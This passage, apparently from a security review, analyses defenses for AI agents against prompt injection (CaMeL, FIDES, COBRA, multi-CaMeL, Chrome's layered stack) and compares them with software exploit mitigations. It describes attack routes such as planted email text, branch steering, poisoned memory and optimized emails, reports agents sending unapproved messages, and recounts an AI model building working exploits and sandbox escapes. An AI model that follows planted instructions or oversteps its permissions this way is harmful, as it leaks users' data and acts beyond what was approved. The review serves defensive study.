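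CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy could, for instance, block any link from an email unless it leads to the supplier's own website.

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks data, but it plans one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every value two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that derives partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the value. When the agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result:

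readers of the summary = readers of the emails ∩ readers of the contract

If Mike, Ana and the user may read the emails but only Ana and the user may read the contract, a summary of both may go to Ana but not to Mike.

FIDES uses these labels to enforce two main policies. One permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other permits the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. The second policy can't stop planted text from triggering a message, but it limits what the message can reveal and to whom.

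Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. The planner may ask to inspect a hidden text, but the code then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions from that point on. Costa and colleagues offer a compromise for small decisions. For example, if the user wants any meeting request added to the calendar, the planner has to know whether the text contains one. A quarantined model can answer yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer. An attacker might make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it.

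### What the guarantees assume

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*. Under this property, if the same sequence of steps runs on two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, everything an outsider can observe must be the same.

The property doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from which steps the agent takes. If the assistant writes to the supplier only when a confidential budget allows an order, sending the message reveals something about the budget. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially require banning publicly visible actions after the agent has read a secret.

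CaMeL and FIDES make the same assumptions about what to trust. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted, while outside data may contain planted text. Neither design therefore addresses a malicious user or a tool whose description contains an attack. The code that runs the plan, the code that attaches and combines labels, and the policies must also be correct.

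A proof about a design does not automatically cover the program that implements it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of f-secure, an earlier system with a proof of security. Its practical version still let untrusted data influence plans indirectly.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how FIDES affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. The table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed without an attack. The last column covers tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent finds along the way.

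| Environment | No protection | Labels and policies only | FIDES | Tasks that depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

On average across the environments, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES about 50%. By the researchers' count, attacks succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent and never against FIDES. Hiding untrusted text helped FIDES complete more tasks, since an agent with only labels and policies averaged about 42%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, this advantage grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

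Descriptions of CaMeL's cost vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its task performance comparable to that of an unprotected agent, while Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for designs of this kind at up to 30% on AgentDojo. Evaluations from 2026 also found substantial losses:

- Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on groups of cooperating agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.
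- Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. It kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.
- Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, ran 40 new attack cases against several defenses. CaMeL let one attack succeed, compared with seven for an undefended agent, but completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, a learned layer that removes planted instructions, let three attacks succeed and completed 90%.

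The difference between one successful attack and three could easily be chance, so the last test alone would favor the learned layer. But the attackers in that test did not adapt to each defense, and PromptArmor offers no guarantee against attackers who do.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to fixed rules, because an unprotected agent in real use often needs a person's approval before every consequential action. They counted the tasks that agents could complete without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. A new version called Prudentia, whose planner is given the policies and plans actions to comply with them, completed 59.1%.

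Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. The code then treats the whole email as trusted, including any planted line the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject harmful requests, but the results for Anthropic's testers make that assumption hard to accept.

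### Egress filters

An agent can follow a sound plan and still send data to the wrong place, particularly if it operates a screen. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for many possibilities. Plans in Foerster and colleagues' study had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. Misleading content on a web page can push the agent into a harmful branch that the planner itself wrote, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. Policies on individual actions help little because the same click might open a tab or confirm a bank transfer.

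*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that checks what leaves the computer. COBRA sends web traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards or refuses each request. By default, the proxy compares the destination with a list of allowed sites. The list is complete before the agent reads any untrusted content, and nothing on a web page can extend it. If COBRA has an approved description of a site, the proxy also checks which operation the request would perform and what data it contains.

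In the office example, the first kind of check would let the assistant visit the supplier's website but not a stranger's. Planted text might still trick the assistant into pasting the contract into the supplier's contact form. The second kind could let the assistant read the price page but block it from submitting the form.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested branch steering on 101 tasks. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against an agent that only separated planning from reading, and never against COBRA. COBRA's task completion was 97% of the second agent's. When the researchers switched off the destination checks, all 24 attacks aimed at those checks succeeded.

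The score is perfect partly because the test counts a harmful action only if it violates the limits in force at that moment. Harm that a badly written limit allows would not appear in the results. The proxy also can't check actions that send no web request, such as deleting a local file.

Meta suggests a simpler filter for a hypothetical travel assistant. The assistant may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself, so it can't write private data into an address. But no egress filter stops data from leaving through a destination it allows. If strangers can read what visitors post on an approved website, planted text can still get an agent to post private data there.

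### Harm that breaks no rule

An agent can send a confidential report to the wrong Mike without violating any of these policies if both Mikes are allowed to read it. The user made the request, the address comes from the company's directory, and no untrusted text is involved. Kolluri and colleagues say that their policies can replace human approval only as a defense against attacks, not as a check on the model's own errors.

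Planted text can also deceive people without changing what the agent does. In step 4 of the plan, the quarantined model writes a summary, which a planted line could make false. Costa and colleagues mention an attack that produces an empty summary. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES with its policies on, but the researchers did not count these as real injections. They attribute such differences partly to attacks that only altered text. Excluding those attacks is reasonable when testing their guarantee, but the company still loses money if Mike orders the wrong parts because of a false summary.

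Rules also fail when the labels are wrong. Chang and colleagues describe a system that trusts every email from inside the organization, so an attacker who works there can plant instructions in a trusted source. The agent's memory creates a similar problem, because an instruction saved from an outsider's email may be treated as trusted in a later session. Chang and colleagues conclude that tracking sources is not enough for such attacks and that developers also need to control what enters memory.

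CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express some sensible policies, such as requiring an agent to eventually close every security ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that examines the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a simplified model of every path execution could take and checks that each path obeys the policy. Because the model is simplified, the check may reject some safe plans.

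### Agents that pass text to each other

Combining agents that each have a guarantee can produce a system without one. Suppose the company splits the office assistant into a coordinator, a mailbox agent and a messaging agent, and protects each with CaMeL. The mailbox agent returns an email containing a planted line. The coordinator never shows the line to its own planner, but includes it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats that request as its user's instruction, so its planner receives the planted line as trusted text.

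Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a working system. They also proved that any such group with at least one untrusted source lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if its agents can freely pass on what their tools return. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planner.

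On an AgentDojo variant for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark is too weak for these figures to prove much, since no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The reasoning about the design is better evidence, as it explains why some attacks got through when each agent had its own CaMeL and why separate channels stop them.

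### Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument

CaMeL and FIDES depend on separating instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this separation leaves much of the problem unaddressed. For example, an email requesting a refund might state that the head of department has approved it. The danger is that this claim may be false, not that the email contains an instruction. But if the claim is true, an agent that ignores it fails to do its job.

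Their argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the approval is real and the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker has invented it and the agent should not. The agent can't verify the claim, so it must pay with the same probability p in both:

chance of paying the attacker = p

chance of refusing the genuine request = 1 − p

The two error rates always add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. The proof doesn't establish that every application has such a pair of situations. That depends on what the agent can verify, for example by checking a digital signature, consulting the company's records or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but this isn't part of the proof.

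They also tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. An attacking model revised its emails to make sending a reply seem appropriate. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimized emails. Emails that worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

The mathematical argument applies to every way of deciding, including fixed rules. A rule that never pays a refund because of an unverified claim sets p to zero. This guarantees that no attacker gets paid, but every genuine request that rests on such a claim also fails. That loss matches the lower completion rates of CaMeL and FIDES.

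The 96.7% result does not carry over to these designs. If the user asks only for a summary, CaMeL's planner should write a program with no sending step, and no email can add one. The attack becomes relevant again if the user asks the assistant to reply where appropriate, because the program then contains a sending step and an outsider's unverified claim may determine whether it runs.

Another of their experiments shows that an instruction can reduce unapproved actions without eliminating them. Each test email combined a permitted request with one that required sending an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of cases. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12%. A permission check that enforced the same rule in code would reduce the rate to zero, but it would also delay harmless external messages until someone approved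 them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend combining the two kinds of layer. A model would judge whether an action suits its context, and a system layer would verify the claims behind the action. The agent has to guess less often when code can verify more of these claims.

### Limiting damage and reducing its frequency

Fixed rules and learned layers reduce different parts of the expected damage:

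expected damage = number of attacks × share that succeed × damage per success

Learned layers lower the share of attacks that succeed, and fixed rules limit the damage a successful attack can do. Suppose a company's agent may make purchases of up to $100 each without confirmation, as in Google's example, and receives 1,000 planted emails a month. If its learned layers miss 1% of them and each miss leads to one purchase, the company loses at most $1,000. If an attacker adapts and every email succeeds, the loss could reach $100,000, even though no purchase breaks the rule. A monthly spending limit of $2,000 would cap the loss in both cases.

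The example shows why the limit has to cover total damage as well as single actions. It also shows how to calculate a worst case, by assuming that every learned layer has failed. The learned layers still matter because without them an attacker could cost the company $2,000 every month and use up the money meant for legitimate purchases.

This combination does not depend on how much the layers' misses overlap. If a rule fully covers a harm, its miss rate for that harm is zero, so the joint miss rate is also zero, whatever the learned layers do. The rule misses all harm outside its scope, such as a false summary, and protection then depends entirely on the other layers. Chang and colleagues likewise conclude that attacks from insiders or mislabeled sources still require a classifier. The rules in Yang's study fall between these two cases, since they often caught what the judge models missed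 but did not guarantee protection against harm in general.

Learned layers can also reduce severity. When Deep and colleagues combined their learned defenses, the few remaining leaks were minor. But a later attempt could still reveal more, whereas a spending limit holds on every attempt as long as the code that enforces it works.

### The permissions that useful agents need

The strongest objection to fixed rules is that they often forbid what people want agents to do. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted, so the user has to pay the bill by hand. Costa and colleagues describe most of their system's failures as intended. Meta likewise expects that its rule will not fit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to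 approve their actions.

Many of the task failures are avoidable, however. Only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks depend on data in this way, yet FIDES with GPT-4o failed a far larger share, often because the model confused variable names or read untrusted text unnecessarily. Better planning models reduce such failures. Prudentia was also tested on browsing agents with simple tasks, such as posting a comment. It blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent with every model tested. The planted instructions often distracted the ordinary agent from its task.

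A better planner can't remove the tradeoff between security and usefulness when a consequential action has to depend on an outsider's text. If a supplier emails new bank details and asks for payment, the assistant can't follow every genuine change without also following some false ones. The company can let the assistant verify the change, for example against a supplier register that email cannot alter, or require a person to approve it. If the assistant can pay without either check, the only guarantee left is its spending limit.

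## What the history of software exploit mitigations shows

Makers of operating systems and browsers have protected their software with layers of imperfect defenses for more than twenty years. Attackers adapt to these defenses, and both sides have published a good deal about which layers failed and why. AI agents are too new to have a similar record.

### Memory corruption and six mitigations

Programs written in C or C++ manage their own memory, and these languages don't check that a program stays within the space it has reserved. If a program reserves 100 bytes for a file name and then copies in a 300-byte name, the extra 200 bytes overwrite whatever lies next to the reserved space. This flaw is called a buffer overflow. Another common flaw is use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up, when other data may already occupy it.

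Such memory-corruption flaws usually just crash the program, but an attacker who chooses the input carefully may be able to change what the program does. An attack that does this is called an exploit. A mitigation makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them.

| Mitigation | What it takes away from the attacker | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Unnoticed changes to the address where the program continues after a function ends. A random value sits in front of the address, and the program stops if that value has changed | Changes to other data; functions that have no canary |
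| Non-executable memory (DEP) | Running new code that the attacker sent in as data | Reuse of code the program already contains |
| Randomized addresses (ASLR) | Knowing where code and data are in memory | Leaks that reveal an address |
| Control-flow integrity | Sending the program to any instruction at all. The program checks jumps against a list of permitted destinations | Permitted destinations; attacks that change only data |
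| Process sandbox | Access to the rest of the computer after taking over one part of a program | Whatever that part may access; flaws in the sandbox |
| Memory tagging | Reaching past one block of memory into the next, or using a block after its release. Each block has a secret tag that every request must match | Overflows inside a single block; leaked tags |

CaMeL applies the older idea of control-flow integrity to an agent's plan instead of a program's jumps.

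### DEP and ASLR as a pair

DEP and ASLR are partial layers that cover each other's gaps. DEP stops attackers from running code they inject, but they can still reuse the plentiful useful code in any large program if they know where it is. ASLR hides that code by loading it at unpredictable addresses. Without DEP, though, attackers can run their own injected code and have much less need to find the program's. The pair comes close to what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, since each layer is strong against the usual way of bypassing the other.

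Microsoft's *Reports of DEP being bypassed* (2010) estimates how much a second layer, address randomization, added to DEP. A security company had sold an exploit that bypassed DEP in Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP, which didn't randomize the addresses of program code. Microsoft estimated that a version modified for Windows Vista or Windows 7, which do randomize them, would work in about 1% of attempts and crash the browser in the rest. Even a successful attacker would still be inside the browser's sandbox, perhaps able to read data but unable to install programs. The 1% is a calculation, because nobody was known to have built such a version.

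Limiting an attack to a 1% success rate protects well only if the attacker can't keep trying. A Microsoft engineer warned that a badly written error handler could defeat ASLR by allowing unlimited attempts, and said that a real exploit had already taken advantage of this.

Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* (December 2010) judged the two mitigations effective against the exploits then in use. Microsoft also acknowledged that attackers could bypass both in some circumstances. Exploits that did so already existed for browsers and other companies' applications, but Microsoft knew of none that worked remotely against the services built into Windows. The same two layers therefore protected some programs better than others, and a single success rate for "DEP plus ASLR" would have hidden the difference.

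### Components without protection

Browsers were harder to protect partly because they load components from many companies. Sotirov and Dowd showed in *Bypassing Browser Memory Protections* (2008) that components without the protections could undermine both DEP and ASLR. On Windows XP and Vista, DEP covered only system processes and programs that opted in by default, and Windows could switch it off if a program loaded an incompatible component. In one example from Vista, Internet Explorer ran with DEP off.

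ASLR was also optional for each component. Microsoft (2008) discussed an exploit by Dowd that worked reliably on Vista because Adobe had not opted in to ASLR for the main file of Flash, a widely used browser plug-in. An unrandomized component gives the attacker code at a known address, and DEP does not prevent the attacker from using that code. Schwartz (2011) explains that such code can let an attacker bypass both ASLR and DEP.

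High average coverage can still leave most browsers with an unprotected component. Suppose a browser loads 50 components and each has a 98% chance of using ASLR, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 use it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two thirds of such browsers would contain at least one component without it.

According to Microsoft's *When ASLR makes the difference*, one unrandomized component can cancel the whole benefit of address space layout randomization (ASLR). An old version of Java loaded such a component into the browser, and many exploits used it. The article also describes two exploits, both found in real attacks, that relied on an unrandomized component in Office. After Microsoft fixed that component, neither exploit worked on fully updated machines. One of them also tried the old Java component as an alternative.

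Microsoft's more general remedy, described in its *Software defense*, was to let Windows 8 applications force randomization on the components they loaded, even if the components' makers had not opted in. This could slow programs down or break them, so Microsoft left it off by default but turned it on for critical applications such as Internet Explorer and Office.

### How one leak weakens several layers

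ASLR works only while the addresses are secret. If a separate flaw lets an attacker read memory, the attacker may find one address in a component and work out the rest from it, because the component moves as a unit. Guessing is then unnecessary. If L is the chance that the attacker has a leak and G is the chance of guessing an address, the attacker learns the address with probability

L + (1 − L) × G

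Older versions of Windows loaded a component at one of 256 possible memory addresses, while Windows 8 used 524,288 for many 64-bit components. Suppose a leak reveals the address to attackers in 10% of cases, and they get one guess in the rest. They learn the address 10.35% of the time with 256 possibilities and 10.0002% of the time with 524,288. Making the address harder to guess hardly helps once leaks are the main problem, just as extra layers hardly help against a common cause of failure in the beta-factor model.

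The leak also weakens every other layer that relied on the secret, so the layers are not independent. DEP becomes weaker because the attacker again knows where to find reusable code. Sotirov and Dowd describe another check, on a program's list of error handlers, that attackers could get past if they learned the address of one particular function.

An address leaked from one program could help an attack on another, because Windows kept a shared component at the same address in every program that used it, sometimes until the computer restarted. Microsoft removed several known sources of leaks in Windows 8 but said the general problem remained. It expected attackers to depend increasingly on leaks, which at least gave them one more difficult condition to meet.

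### Fifty-one defenses in one kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls everything else on the computer. In *SoK*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared 51 defenses for the Linux kernel with 121 published exploits. They divided an exploit into three phases: causing memory corruption, turning the corruption into a useful ability such as writing to chosen memory, and using that ability to reach the attacker's goal. They found 64 recurring attack steps across these phases, 23 of which no defense covered.

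A study of 51 software exploit defenses classified 31 as bypassable or obsolete. Four pairs of defenses duplicated each other, and another four pairs protected well only when both defenses in the pair were on. An administrator could not distinguish these cases by counting active defenses. Four of the ten Linux distributions in the study also had unsuitable settings.

All 33 exploits that reused existing kernel code could get past randomized kernel addresses, but only 4 of 70 exploits that redirected the kernel's execution could get past control-flow integrity. However, Hu and colleagues collected exploits published since 2015, and Linux gained its current form of control-flow integrity only at the end of 2022. Most of the attackers had to deal with randomization but had no reason to prepare for control-flow integrity. The low figure of 4 out of 70 therefore partly reflects testing against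 a fixed set of attacks, which also made prompt-injection defenses look strong.

### Removing the flaws instead

Memory-safe languages prevent most memory-corruption flaws. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects ordinary code that might use memory after freeing it, and Rust's runtime checks stop a program before it accesses data outside a list's bounds. Developers can bypass some of these checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

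As Google adopted Rust, a memory-safe language, Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70% (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). Google concentrated on new code and did not have to rewrite the whole system. By 2025, its developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

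Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. One case is too few for an exact rate, but even with five or six, the C and C++ rate would be roughly a thousand times higher. The greater uncertainty is that the Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws.

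Removing flaws also strengthens the mitigations that remain. Vander Stoep points out that attackers can chain flaws together to get past defenses, so having many flaws undermines a good design. Suppose an exploit needs one flaw that leaks an address and another that changes memory. Twenty of each give an attacker up to 400 pairs to try. With two of each, there are at most four pairs, so a tenfold reduction in flaws cuts the number of possible chains a hundredfold.

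Mitigations usually slow programs down, whereas Rust seems to have saved Google's developers work. They undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Google did not assign tasks to languages at random, so part of the difference may be because Rust was used for easier tasks.

A memory-safe language still needs other layers around it. Google's one Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in an image library, which Google caught before release. Android's memory allocator, the component that hands out memory to programs, surrounds some blocks with areas that programs cannot access. This made the overflow impossible to exploit and turned silent corruption into a crash, but some Android devices use a different allocator and would not have had this protection. The crash report also did not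 clearly identify an overflow, which delayed the response.

### Apple's tests against whole exploit chains

Apple has a lot of existing C and C++ code to protect, so it added a strong mitigation while writing new code in Swift, its memory-safe language. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, an engineering report from 2025, describes how the company combined memory tagging with allocators that keep different types of data apart. The allocators protect large areas of memory, and tagging covers the smaller blocks that the allocators can't separate. When a request has the wrong tag, the processor blocks it immediately and the operating system can end the program. The original tagging design also has a mode that reports errors later, which Apple rejected because it gives attackers time to act.

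Memory tagging depends on keeping the tags secret, so it could fail in the same way as ASLR. Apple's engineers therefore looked for indirect leaks as well as flaws that reveal memory. They had learned from an earlier mitigation, whose first version leaked information through tiny timing differences. Apple says researchers found a timing leak in the memory tagging on Google's Pixel phones.

Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype hardware. The team took exploit chains from real spyware attacks and tried to rebuild them for the new system. Because these chains were older than the defense and Apple expected attackers to adapt, the team also chose recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive and worked through every way of exploiting them.

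The team could not rebuild any of the chains, even by replacing blocked flaws with new ones. In the six chains that Apple illustrates, the new protections stop the attack at several steps, so an attacker who gets past one step may still be stopped at a later one. Some flaws survived, such as overflows that stay inside one block, but the team found them too rare and unreliable to complete an attack.

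This is a better test than trying old attacks on separate layers, because the attackers knew the defense and had to reach a final goal. But Apple was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many chains it tried or how much effort went into each. It also says perfect security does not exist and claims only that attacks will become much more expensive.

In May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of its kind against a Mac with this protection switched on. The exploit combined two vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, according to extracts in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find the flaws and build the exploit. CyberInsider notes that the attack starts from an account on the computer. It therefore doesn't reproduce a spyware chain that breaks into a phone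 from outside, and Apple's result for those chains may still hold. But it shows that the protection can fail against flaws and techniques that Apple didn't test.

### Friction and hard barriers

An AI model that can write exploits makes mitigations that mostly slow an attacker down less valuable. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) distinguishes defenses that rely on friction from those that impose hard barriers. Friction makes an attack tedious. Suppose getting past a mitigation takes 200 hours of routine work. That may deter a human team, but a hundred copies of a model could finish in two hours if they can divide the work. A hard barrier stops the attack until the attacker finds another flaw, however many copies are running.

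Carlini and colleagues count randomized kernel addresses and non-executable memory as hard barriers, but randomized addresses are a barrier only while they stay secret. The same report describes the model getting past them by combining a flaw that reads memory with one that changes it. In another case, the Linux kernel revealed an address on purpose. Whether a layer is a barrier or only friction can therefore depend on the rest of the system. The attacker's 1% chance of success in Microsoft's estimate is a serious obstacle if every failure causes a visible crash, but only friction if the attacker can retry unnoticed.

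Linux's layered defenses stopped some of Mythos Preview's attacks but not others. The model found many flaws that a remote attacker could trigger, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's defense in depth. The model did better when it started with an ordinary account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it gained full control by combining two to four vulnerabilities. Building one attack from already known flaws took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to assemble complete attacks worried Anthropic's testers most.

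On FreeBSD, another operating system, the model took full control of a server remotely through a 17-year-old flaw. No stack canary protected the vulnerable function, though Anthropic's researchers might have expected one from the source code. The compiler added canaries only to functions with text buffers, and the programmer had declared this buffer as a list of integers. FreeBSD also didn't randomize its kernel's address. Sotirov and Dowd had described a similar gap in Windows in 2008, where the compiler left canaries out of some functions to save time. Both systems had canaries but left some attack paths unprotected, and in FreeBSD it took a working exploit to reveal the gap.

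The report's best-known number is the 181 working exploits that Mythos Preview wrote for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs from web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote two in several hundred attempts. The test imitated one Firefox process without the browser's process sandbox or other outer defenses. The results therefore show a large increase in the ability to complete one stage of an attack, but they don't measure how often the model could take over a computer through Firefox.

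Attacks can also escape sandboxes. Carlini and colleagues report a separate attack that combined four vulnerabilities to escape an unnamed browser's sandboxes. They withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched, and they give no success rate.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a mitigation that worked. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering shared templates that a more powerful part of the browser relied on. Mozilla locked the templates by default instead of fixing each case. This removed the whole route, so repeated attempts would not help. Mozilla's logs later showed AI models trying this kind of escape many times and failing because of the change.

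### Lessons for agents

DEP and ASLR complement each other, and developers of agents can choose layers that do the same by asking what an attacker would do after getting past the first one. If planted text gets past a classifier, the attacker still needs access to private data, such as email, and a way to send it out. A permission check on the mailbox and an egress filter cover those two steps. A second classifier would help less, because the attacker has already solved a similar problem.

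An agent's tools can leave gaps much like those left by the unprotected browser components. An office assistant with a strict filter on outgoing email may still leak the contract through a newly installed calendar tool that sends invitations to strangers. Microsoft's experience suggests that protection should apply to every tool by default, without requiring tool builders to opt in. Developers also need to test each path, because a diagram of the stack can include a layer that some calls never reach.

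Layers that depend on secrecy, such as MELON's hidden check, need a plan for when the secret leaks. If several layers rely on the same secret, such as undisclosed instructions, one leak may weaken them all. Limits on repeated attempts also matter, as they do for ASLR.

Hard barriers are the exploit mitigations that carry over most directly to AI agents. Anthropic, writing about its own agents, points out that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them, whether the cause is a user, an outside attacker or the model itself. In agent designs that enforce fixed rules, the exceptions that users and developers approve are the equivalent of unsafe code in a memory-safe language.

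### Where the comparison fails

Memory safety has an exact specification. A program either stays within the memory it reserved or it doesn't, so a compiler or processor can check the rule regardless of the program's purpose. But whether an assistant should follow an instruction in an email depends on who sent it, what the user wants and sometimes facts outside the conversation. Nobody can write down in advance which requests are harmful, so no comparable check can reject them all.

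Errors by agents are more like logic bugs than memory flaws. In a logic bug, a program runs normally but does something its designers didn't intend, such as letting a stranger log in. Carlini and colleagues found logic bugs much harder to confirm, because they have no equivalent of the automatic checker that confirms memory flaws almost perfectly. All 112 memory flaws that an earlier model reported in Firefox proved real. Most of Android's remaining vulnerabilities are also outside the class that Rust is designed to prevent.

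When Windows picks one of 524,288 positions at random, an attacker without a leak has the same small chance of guessing it whatever the attack looks like. A classifier has no fixed miss rate, because the rate depends on which cases the attacker chooses. Multiplying failure probabilities is therefore much better justified for layers built on random secrets than for learned layers, as long as the secrets are separate and stay secret.

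Software flaws are also easier to repair than flaws in a learned layer. A developer can find the faulty line, change it and check that the same input no longer causes harm. A learned layer has no such line, and although its developers can train it on a successful attack, a reworded version may still work and the training may change how it classifies harmless messages. Software repair can still be slow. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found.

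Finally, failed exploits often cause crashes. A crash alerts the defender, uses up one of the attacker's attempts and may preserve evidence of the flaw. A failed planted instruction usually gives no such signal, because the office assistant produces the summary the user asked for. The user may receive the same summary even when the instruction succeeds and the assistant sends the contract to a stranger. Fixed-rule layers can supply part of the missing signal. If the mail server blocks a message to an outside address, it can log the attempt and suspend the assistant's access until someone has checked what prompted the message.

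## Evidence from deployed agents and reported incidents

Companies that run AI agents publish incident reports, attack test results and descriptions of their stacks. This evidence covers complete systems, which most experiments do not. But the companies choose what to test and publish, so their figures are harder to interpret than those from a controlled study.

### The layers around Chrome's browsing agent

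*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the layered defenses Google designed for an agent that clicks, types and shops in the user's own browser. Users are already logged in to many sites there, so an instruction planted in a product review or advertisement could lead the agent to their bank or email account.

| Layer | What it does | Learned or fixed-rule |
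|---|---|---|
| Training and prompting | Teach the planning model to prefer the user's instructions to anything on a web page | Learned |
| Injection classifier | Checks every page the agent opens and stops actions that result from planted text | Learned |
| User Alignment Critic | Vetoes proposed actions that don't serve the user's goal | Learned |
| Origin sets | Limit which websites the agent may read and which it may act on during a task | Code enforces the limits, but a model helps set them |
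| Web address check | Restricts addresses that the model writes to known, public ones | Fixed-rule |
| User confirmation | Pauses before sensitive sites, sign-ins, purchases and messages | Both, followed by a person's decision |

Suppose a user asks the agent to check a supplier's prices, and a stranger has left a comment on the page instructing it to open the user's webmail and copy a contract. The classifier may catch the comment, or the planning model may ignore it. If both fail, the critic receives a proposal to open a mailbox during a price check. It receives only a description of the action, not the page's text, so the comment cannot influence it directly. The agent also cannot visit the mail site until Chrome adds it to the task's permitted sites.

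The critic and the site limits are not fully independent, because a variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. The same misjudgment could lead the critic to approve the action and its variant to approve the site. Google built both the critic and the planning model on Gemini, so they may also share some errors, although they receive different information.

Google's first release was also simpler than the design. It used a single list of sites the agent could both read and act on, with no separate list of read-only sites. If a task involves both the mailbox and the supplier's page, that list does not stop the agent from pasting an email into the supplier's contact form. The critic or the user would have to stop it.

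The confirmations also vary in strength. Code checks each site against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause".

Google attacks this stack continuously with automatically generated malicious sites and uses the attack success rate to judge each engineering change. Outsiders can examine how the layers depend on each other, but they can't tell how much protection any layer adds because Parker gives none of these rates.

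### Published attack success rates

Developers that publish such rates usually do so in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer that publishes numbers on prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks these numbers down by type of task, number of attempts and use of safeguards. The table adds figures for later models, taken from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

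| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
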